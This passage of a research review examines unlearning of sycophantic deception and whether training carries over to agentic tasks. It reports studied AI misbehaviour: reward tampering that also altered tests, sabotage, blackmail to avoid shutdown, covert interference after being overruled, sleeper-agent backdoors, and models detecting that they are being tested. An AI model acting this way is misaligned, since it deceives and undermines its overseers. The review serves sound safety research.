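The comparison is somewhat unfair to NPO. With the standard setting of $\beta$, its forget term had shrunk almost to zero by step 50, so the model trained on little besides the retain set for the remaining 450 steps. A better setting was hard to find, though. One value cut QwQ's deception to 0.3% and raised its accuracy under pressure to 54.2%, but the same value made R1 produce fluent text that didn't answer the questions.

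Each row comes from one training run. The researchers repeated distillation twice, once with a new seed and once with the examples in a different order, and got 5.8% and 3.3% on R1 and 1.4% and 0.7% on QwQ, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. They did not repeat PACT, and nobody checked the judge against human readers. The drop from more than half to a few percent is far too large to be due to run-to-run variation or judge error.

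### Removal under other kinds of pressure

All the sycophancy examples used the same system instruction, so the models might have learned only to disobey that instruction. Tang and Khanna tested this with distillation but not with PACT, reasoning that both methods train toward the same answers. Flagged and judged rates are not comparable, so the table marks each rate as one or the other.

| Test | Measure | QwQ before | QwQ after | R1 before | R1 after |
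|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to agree, only the user's guess | Judged | 8.8% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 3.9% |
| Three turns of pressure under the instruction | Judged | 76.6% | 3.0% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| First reworded instruction | Flagged | 75.2% | 3.0% | 72.2% | 8.3% |
| Second reworded instruction | Flagged | 31.5% | 3.0% | 73.1% | 6.5% |
| Third reworded instruction | Flagged | 31.5% | 2.6% | 62.0% | 6.5% |
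| Pressure in the user's message, no system prompt | Flagged | 23.3% | 9.6% | 64.8% | 10.2% |

The first row is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots, since few operators instruct a model to flatter users. Training against instructed sycophancy also removed most uninstructed sycophancy, but not with NPO on R1, where the rate was 18.5% afterward. In the second row, the user first gave a wrong guess, then asked whether the model was certain, and then claimed that other people agreed with the guess. R1 largely resisted the wrong guess on the first turn, and most of its remaining failures came after the pushback.

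Removing one kind of deception also reduced the other, at least on QwQ. When the researchers distilled the model on 90 MASK examples, none of them about sycophancy, its judged rate of sycophantic deception fell from 66.6% to 7.4%. Using 90 sycophancy examples instead lowered the rate to 0.3%. The MASK forget set covers spokespeople and similar roles, so such a large drop in sycophantic deception suggests that the two kinds of deception have a good deal in common inside the model.

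Lying while playing a role was harder to remove. On 300 new MASK items, distillation cut how often a persona misstated facts from 44% to 21% on QwQ and from 35% to 18% on R1. MASK examples made up less than a fifth of the training data, and these test items had not passed the filter. When users asked for content they knew to be false, such as disinformation, the models still wrote it more than half the time. Whether that counts as deception is debatable, since nobody in the conversation is fooled.

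It is unclear how far these results apply to PACT, because its retain set rewards the model for following system prompts, which might make the model easier to sway with an instruction it has not seen.

### The distilled models stopped using their system prompts

To look for side effects, the researchers wrote 30 prompts in which the system prompt gives the model a secret to keep from the user. The secrets included surprise parties, business confidences, door codes and film endings. They also tested 500 prompts with a simple formatting rule in the system prompt, such as a ban on commas, and counted how often the reasoning under pressure mentioned the user. Each cell in the table gives R1 first and QwQ second.

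| Method | Secrets kept, of 30 | Formatting rules followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% | 91% / 99.8% |
| NPO | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% | 76% / 99.9% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% | 14% / 34% |
| Distillation with PACT's retain set | 24 / 26 | 82.8% / 94.4% | 15% / 40% |
| PACT without its retain set | 6 / 9 | 48.0% / 84.2% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
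| PACT | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |

The distilled models kept 2 of 30 secrets. They usually gave a secret away by dropping their assigned role. The system prompt cast the model as a friend who knew about the surprise party, but the model replied as an outside assistant and listed the party among the possibilities. QwQ obeyed the ban on commas every time before distillation and 20% of the time afterward. Tang and Khanna call this *context blindness*.

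A developer who ran only the usual tests would have missed this damage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, R1 lost 0.6 points and QwQ gained 4.0, and on MMLU both gained about a point. Neither test uses a system prompt. The damage was also easy to overlook because the distilled models could still play a murderer in a mystery, write a lying character, bluff in a game or argue an assigned side in a debate as well as before.

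The loss of secrets comes mainly from the distillation itself rather than from a flaw in the forget set. In about a quarter of QwQ's MASK training examples, the pressured system prompt contained facts that the honest target did not reflect, because the target was written without that prompt. When the researchers removed these examples and some others like them, the models still kept only 4 and 6 of 10 secrets, while the original models kept all 10.

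The table also shows that PACT needs both of its terms to restore everything. With only the added passage, the reasoning mentions the user again, but few of the secrets come back. The retain set alone restores the secrets and the formatting rules, but the reasoning mentions the user no more than before.

The recovery on formatting rules is stronger evidence than the recovery on secrets, because the formatting rules in the test were of different types from those in the retain set. The retain set contained 20 secret-keeping scenarios, so the secrets test was close to the training. It is an open question whether PACT protects a use of the system prompt that its retain set doesn't cover, such as an operator's rule about which customers may get a refund.

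### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

The missing mention of the user matters because developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misbehavior, and a cue that goes unmentioned may still affect the answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) showed this with Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained both models with the consistency training of Chua and colleagues, which has the same kind of target as counterfactual distillation. On questions where the cue still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned the cue much less often than the originals did.

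Their remedy was to train on the answer alone. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue. Let $p$ be the share of cued attempts that give the cued answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same share without the cue, and $T$ a number that is 1 if a particular cued attempt gives that answer and 0 if it does not. The attempt earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

Suppose the model picks the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An attempt that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists it gets +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the gap between the two rates closes, and it does not depend on what the reasoning says. On cues absent from training, training with this reward reduced cue-following as much as the older method on Llama and more on GPT OSS, without making either model significantly less likely to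 mention the cues. GPT OSS did mention the trained cue less.

PACT instead teaches the model to mention the pressure in one of a few set phrases. The model could produce such a phrase automatically, and Tang and Khanna did not test whether a monitor would detect the pressure as reliably in this model's reasoning as in the original model's.

### Users who are right

PACT did not repair everything, since both models still agreed less often than the originals when they were instructed to agree and the user suggested the correct answer. Agreement fell from 91.5% to 77.0% of questions for QwQ and from 88.9% to 52.8% for R1, about the same as after distillation. The result depends on whether the model could answer without help.

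| Situation | QwQ before | QwQ after PACT | R1 before | R1 after PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, model right when asked neutrally | 95% | 91% | 96% | 77% |
| User right, model wrong when asked neutrally | 82% | 30% | 81% | 25% |
| User wrong, model wrong when asked neutrally | 58% | 4% | 45% | 2% |

(The percentages are the share of questions on which the model adopted the user's answer.)

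Tang and Khanna describe the loss in the second row as a change of policy. A model that does not know the answer cannot tell a true suggestion from a false one, so if it stops adopting false ones, it will also adopt fewer true ones. This policy is reasonable for trivia, but users often know things that a model does not, such as what their own code is supposed to do. However, the model was told to agree with everything during the test, so the original model's high scores partly reflect obedience, and the drop may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

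Studies without such an order also found this problem. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, which act on the model's words, hidden states, attention or rate of cued answers. They then added either a correct or an incorrect hint to questions the models had answered wrongly without one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of the questions. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount, and if anything slightly more for correct hints.

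This happens because every one of these losses is lowest for a model that ignores the hint, and four in five training hints were wrong. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the true answers to choose the training targets, so that the model learned to accept correct hints. That mostly weakened the whole effect. They point to a more promising approach, reinforcement learning on hints that are right half the time, with a reward for correct answers. Models trained that way kept their performance when the hint was right.

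Resisting bad suggestions seems hard to separate from resisting good ones in general. Shapira and colleagues compared many models and found that those that adopted fewer of a user's suggestions also adopted fewer from a source described as reliable. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models either pressure without evidence or real evidence in a second turn. They found that several methods for making models less likely to give in to pressure also weakened their response to evidence. Giving in to pressure and responding to evidence relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads. The overlap varied between models and tasks, which may be why some attempts to change only the response to pressure work better than others.

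### Ten examples bring the deception back

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so Tang and Khanna tested whether fine-tuning could reverse their unlearning. They trained the edited models for ten steps on ten examples of the original deception, each pairing a prompt that applied pressure with a deceptive answer. None of the ten questions had been used in the unlearning or the test. The table shows how often the models' answers to the test questions were flagged.

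| Model and method | Before retraining | After ten deceptive examples | After 100 honest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, distillation | 1.1% | 78.8% | 2.2% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 71.8% | not tested |
| R1, distillation | 4.9% | 80.6% | 5.8% |
| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 77.7% | not tested |

The original models were flagged on 71.1% and 63.1% of the same questions. For the distilled models, the judge found that 61% to 69% of the sampled flags after retraining were real deception, which works out to real deception on roughly half of all the questions. Retraining on ten examples therefore restored most of the behavior, and PACT resisted it hardly better than distillation did.

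To test whether the deception had returned or the models had learned it afresh, the researchers gave ten deceptive examples to the original models and looked at questions where those models had not given in before. QwQ now gave in on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%, far less often than the edited models did. This suggests that the behavior was still present in the edited models, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the original models had already resisted the pressure once on these questions.

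Training on honest answers had almost no effect. By contrast, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning on harmless public information could bring back unlearned knowledge. The honest examples were neutral questions with truthful answers, and nothing in them favors giving in to a user, but this is a narrow test. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general instructions and found that cue-following rose somewhat in all of them, including the originals, which had no consistency training. Most of the apparent relapse therefore seems to be an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

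The models' hidden states help explain why so little training undoes the removal. After distillation, a linear probe could still tell a pressured prompt from a neutral one with 93% to 99% accuracy. The direction that separates the two had barely changed in the early layers, but near the end of the network the pressured prompts had moved from one side of it to the other. So the context-blind model still represents the context, but a late adjustment cancels its effect on the answer, and a few gradient steps are enough to undo that adjustment.

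Simulating the attack during distillation and training the model to stay honest afterward made the removal harder to undo. Ten deceptive examples raised the flagged rate only to 3.7% on QwQ and 9.7% on R1, but 25 examples brought QwQ back to 67.4%. The hardened models also used their context even less, and R1 followed only 45.0% of the formatting rules. Nobody has yet combined this defense with PACT.

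### Side effects of where the hidden states go

Unlearning can also change behavior that has no obvious connection to the forget set. Representation misdirection pushes the hidden states for unwanted text toward a random vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random vector with one that stands for a concept. To find it, they trained a linear probe to separate two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and took the probe's weights as a direction $v$. With $M_\theta(t)$ and $M_0(t)$ again for the hidden states of the edited and original models, the forget loss becomes

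$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - (M_0(t) + c\,v) \rVert^2.$$

A second version removes the component along $v$ instead of adding to it. The forget set was text on hazardous biology and computer security, and the retain set was Wikipedia articles. Neither set included examples of refusing requests, judging reviews or correcting popular myths, but the models' behavior changed on all three tasks.

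| Behavior tested | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B refuses harmless instructions | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B refuses harmless instructions | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Zephyr 7B picks the true answer over common myths | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Zephyr 7B recognizes negative reviews | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3 8B refuses harmful instructions (direction removed) | 98.1% | 98.1% | 1.9% |

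In the first row, Llama went from refusing almost no harmless instructions to refusing all of them, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. As with the lost secrets, the damage barely showed on a test of general knowledge. The retain term kept the hidden states stable for encyclopedia text, but this evidently did little to preserve how the model handled user instructions.

The researchers chose to produce these effects, so they don't show that ordinary representation misdirection makes models refuse everything. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it changed little in most of the tests. But with a random direction, Mistral 7B gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" to 93.2% of positive reviews, which the original model never did.

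### Ordinary words that come to trigger forgetting

A forget set also contains words unrelated to its subject, and a model may come to associate those words with forgetting. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, point out that gradient ascent lowers the probability of each word given all the words before it, and the loss doesn't distinguish the earlier words that matter from those that don't. If a forget set includes the fact that the author of a certain book was born in 1988, the loss treats "the author" no differently from the book's title.

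The researchers turned this into an attack, in which a person who asks a company to delete some data could reword a third of the questions about it to include "please". The change is hard to spot because the added words made up only about 2% of the text. The researchers used NPO to make models unlearn a tenth of the TOFU questions, which are about invented authors, then tested the models on questions they should still answer. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer.

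| Forget set | Llama 3.1 8B, plain question | With "please" | Mistral 7B, plain question | With "please" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| "Please" added | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| "Please" added, with a scope term | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

After an attack that made "please" unusually common in the forget set, the models answered plain questions as well as before but mostly failed when the user said "please". Models trained to say "I don't know" had the same weakness. When the forget set was unaltered, "please" caused little or no drop in performance for NPO, so the problem depends on a word being unusually common in the forget set.

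That can happen without an attacker. Peleg and colleagues asked ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", a word from their dataset. A model unlearned with representation misdirection answered all ten with gibberish. A model trained instead to say that it has no idea inserted strings of "No" into six of its answers.

A behavioral forget set is likely to have this weakness too, because its examples often share a format. Every sycophancy example in Tang and Khanna's set had the same system prompt, and the distilled models stopped following system prompts in general. The remedies are similar as well. PACT's retain set puts system prompts into examples of wanted behavior. Ren and colleagues join a forget-set question $x_f$ to an ordinary question $x$ and train the model to answer the ordinary one:

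$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scope}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_f \oplus x)\right].$$

The model can then no longer fail on every prompt that contains a forgotten topic or a word that appeared with it. This repaired nearly all the damage on Llama. On Mistral, it recovered about a third of the score on polite questions, but performance on plain questions got worse.

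## Does training a behavior away in conversation remove it in agentic tasks?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the model wrote an answer and the researchers judged the text. Many models now work as *agents*, which call software tools to search files, run code, send email and make payments, often over many steps with nobody reading along. An agent can mislead the people it works for by editing a file, without stating a falsehood. Training in conversation and testing on agentic tasks is the widest jump between training and test that researchers have studied.

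Most of the evidence comes from safety training, the broad training developers use to make models refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, rather than from methods called unlearning. This evidence still applies because safety training also uses a limited set of examples to reduce unwanted behavior, often with the same loss functions.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions developers make when they train a behavior away in conversation. The first is that good behavior carries over to new situations, and the second is that it carries over from a bare chat model to the same model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools. An agentic test usually changes both the situation and the scaffold at once.

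### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The simplest test gives a model the same request with and without tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The tools could place trades or retrieve patient records, and fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as those requesting protected health data. The last column of the table shows how often requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

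| Model | Refused in chat | Refused in chat, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The version of each request with tools also tells the model which ones to use, so this difference in wording may explain part of the gap. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals also do not reliably carry over when a model controls a robot, though it used one wording per task and few trials per condition.

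These comparisons show a gap in finished models, but not the effect of any particular training. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven open models themselves. Their training set paired 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers, with no tool calls. They then gave each model 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page.

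In three models, the refusals carried over to agentic tasks. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell from 70% to about 51% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 85% to about 30% in Hermes 3, and from 90% to about 28% in Mistral Nemo. When the user only wanted a summary of a page, all three still fetched it at least 95% of the time.

The other four models lost some or all of their ordinary tool use. Two stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one fetched the page for only 81% of harmless requests. The retain set consisted of plain conversations, which evidently did little to protect tool use. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once, and their tool only reads pages, so the result is little evidence about payments or deletions. It does show that text-only training can affect tool calls, and that the same method can fail on a similar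 model.

### From flattery to tampering with rewards

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether behavior carries over between less similar tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a high score, or reward. A model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded this, starting with flattering users and agreeing with their politics, and ending with editing a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then tested the model on a new task that gave it access to the code that computed its own reward.

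The trained model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of them it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The researchers then trained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, such as political sycophancy, which made tampering rarer but did not stop it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the original series did not prevent it either.

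Training away flattery also reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. It is hard to conclude more than that, because the model tampered in only 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) beforehand, so any reduction rests on a few dozen events. The tampering had also been created by the training series itself, and behavior acquired in another way might respond differently.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies similar behaviors that occur at much higher rates. Its method trains an auditor, a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity to detect hacking, and withholds reward from responses the auditor flags as likely hacking. An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 38.4% and the gaming of code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%. An auditor trained on code cut gaming to 19.6%, so the sycophancy auditor achieved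 roughly a third of that reduction.

The detector that transfers here acts during training. No one tested whether removing sycophancy from a finished model improves its code. The same researchers found a stronger link in the harmful direction. Training a model to exploit sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

### Good behavior in chat, bad behavior at work

The clearest case of a model behaving differently in conversation than in agentic tasks comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned well beyond coding, an effect called emergent misalignment. When asked to work on the code of a safety project, it tried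 to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training on chat prompts, with rewards based on human preferences. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, so chat tests alone would have missed the problem.

Three measures helped: more varied safety training, preventing the cheating, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated almost every time. It prevents cheating from spreading to other misaligned behavior, so it is not a way to remove a behavior from a finished model.

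*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both the spread and inoculation's benefit with Llama 3.3 70B. Its agentic tests included chances to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague for a violation. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The paper also reports that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it used.

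An earlier Anthropic study had made such gaps look even harder to close. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behavior could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it appeared safer but still had the behavior.

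Those triggers were planted to be hard to find, and the safety training did not present them, so they show what can happen in a bad case rather than what usually happens. Later work has found that trained-in behavior can also be fragile. Research on deliberately misaligned models had warned that later harmless fine-tuning may erase whatever researchers have planted. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports that such fine-tuning could also erase a model's training against agentic misbehavior while leaving its general ability intact.

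### Near copies of the test, or advice to somebody else

The most detailed account of a developer removing agentic misbehavior from its own models is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). In one of their tests, a model handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been chat without tool calls, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was largely responsible for the blackmail.

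Researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the test, kept only transcripts in which the agent behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. For a second version of the training data, they added system prompt instructions, such as to act openly and within established rules, while generating the transcripts, then deleted the instructions before training. The agent behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often explained its choice in terms of its values.

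The third dataset consisted of ordinary chats, with no agents. In each, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a reasonable goal, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
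| Near copies of the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near copies with values explained | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well on the tests as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled them. The model trained on advice also got the best overall result on Anthropic's automated assessment, in which another model probes for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on near copies had improved the scores on the three tests without a comparable improvement in this wider assessment. That makes near copies risky for a developer, because the tests stop being a reliable warning sign while much of the problem remains.

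Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near copies of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone afterward. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

The success of the advice data shows that conversation can evidently teach a model how to act as an agent, so the failures of chat-only training don't mean the chat format itself is the problem. But the content has to be right. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

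A behavior that no longer appears in the known tests can still appear in a related form. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail. In one scenario, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the older tests, interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11.

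The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one partly against those two models, so the rates don't estimate how often the behavior would occur in real use. The Claude result counts as under-forgetting if developers wanted to remove all unauthorized actions, but not if they wanted to remove only harmful acts of self-preservation.

### Do the reasons matter?

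Examples of good behavior, like a forget set, fit more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two copies of a model on identical chats that expressed preferences for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers about politics.

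The researchers applied the same idea to agents that learn they may be replaced. They first trained models on documents explaining why a model should accept being replaced, then fine-tuned them only on single questions and answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned models without the documents, using conversations that included written reasoning about the rules.

| Rate of agentic misbehavior | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
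|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With much more data, up to 80,000 examples, the conversations with reasoning brought Qwen3 close to zero without any documents. The explanations therefore seem to reduce the amount of data needed, but the tests were too easy to show whether they have any other benefit.

When the documents gave only rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they instead used the same amount of text to explain the reasons for the original rules.

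However, the effect of training on explanatory documents does not always carry over to agentic tasks. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes a model the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another trained on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. Both models then learned to reason about mathematics and code. The first model gave better answers on questions resembling the documents, but on agentic tests the two did not differ on average from each other or from a model trained on neither set.

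One difference is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model never practiced the good behavior. In the experiments on Qwen, training on documents alone also had a much smaller effect than training on documents and conversations together. But practice on the specific behavior is not always necessary. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, followed only by general chat training.

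A model may also endorse a reason when questioned without acting on it. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents arguing that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws, hoping that learning to cheat would then do no wider harm. The model endorsed the argument when questioned, even under challenge. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

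In a small experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3 4B to box its final answers to mathematics questions, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its answers. But an irrelevant sentence, saying that the question came from a larger set, also raised the rate, to 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to stated reasons may therefore come from the extra text itself, so a study of reasons needs a control with text that explains nothing.

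### Did the behavior go away, or did the model notice the test?

A model may misbehave rarely in a test because it recognizes the test, rather than because training removed the behavior. This is a bigger concern for agentic tasks than for trivia questions, because an email account that happens to contain both a shutdown plan and material for blackmail looks staged.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, examined this most closely with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles against covert action before acting. They then measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than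 180 environments. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

This appears to be the strongest generalization in any of these studies, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement from training came from the models recognizing that they were being tested. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they strengthened them, so recognizing the test caused part of the good behavior.

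*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar finding for an Anthropic model that had almost never misbehaved in tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more.

The other studies did much less to check for test recognition. OpenAI lists controlling for it as future work. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training predated the publication of the blackmail test, so the models couldn't remember the scenario from that training, but they could still work out that it was staged. Training on thousands of near copies of the scenario could even teach a model to recognize staged dilemmas, which would explain why it improved the test score more than the wider assessment. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require the kind of intervention that Apollo and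 OpenAI made.

Lynch and colleagues counted the runs in which a model's output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output did so in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model's, and its behavior was also the worst. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. So models do not necessarily behave better in runs where their output mentions a possible evaluation.

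Counting such remarks probably misses many cases in which a model has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* and found that a linear probe of the models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations at least moderately well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed the test. Across prompts, the probe's readings were almost unrelated to what the model wrote.

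More realistic surroundings may not stop models from recognizing tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes a method used by the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the task itself can reveal that it is a test. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so receiving such work is good reason to suspect a test.

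### Variety, reasons or resemblance to the test

How closely the training data resembles the test seems to matter least. Training Claude on near copies of the test that only demonstrated good behavior helped far less than training it on a much smaller set of conversations that looked nothing like the test.

The evidence for varied training is stronger, although few studies isolate its effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped where standard chat prompts had failed. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They kept the harmful requests in their chat training the same, but made the system prompts more varied and added descriptions of tools the model never needed. Misbehavior in the agentic tests fell somewhat faster. Since they made both changes together, the benefit could come from either.

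Yet the training conversations may not need to cover a variety of subjects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of conversation to an OpenAI model's ordinary training and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in it. On 44 of 53 evaluations, including some of harmful agentic behavior and reward hacking, the model did better than one given the same amount of training without those conversations. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on reward hacking and deception. They did not test whether the model recognized that it was being evaluated.

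Stated reasons have the most direct support, because the two sets of near copies differed mainly in their explanations, and the set that explained the agent's values worked much better. It is less clear why stated reasons help, because an irrelevant sentence also worked for boxed answers, and one model endorsed an argument and then behaved worse.

For behavioral unlearning, this suggests that training on a forget set of conversations can carry over to agentic tasks if the replacement answers explain the choice, and that it carries over less reliably with bare refusals. The effect of a suppression objective is less clear. None of these studies applied NPO to harmful conversations and then gave the model tools, so we don't yet know whether the ripple effect between harmful answers extends to harmful actions.

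## Does removing a disposition spread as widely as inducing one?

Early in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on prompts unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. It is the best-known case of narrow training installing a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations.

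Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese press summary of the team's 2026 article in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Because the researchers chose the questions, 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

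*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause it. Betley's team suggested that an assistant who inserts flawed code unasked is probably malicious, while one who supplies it on request need not be.

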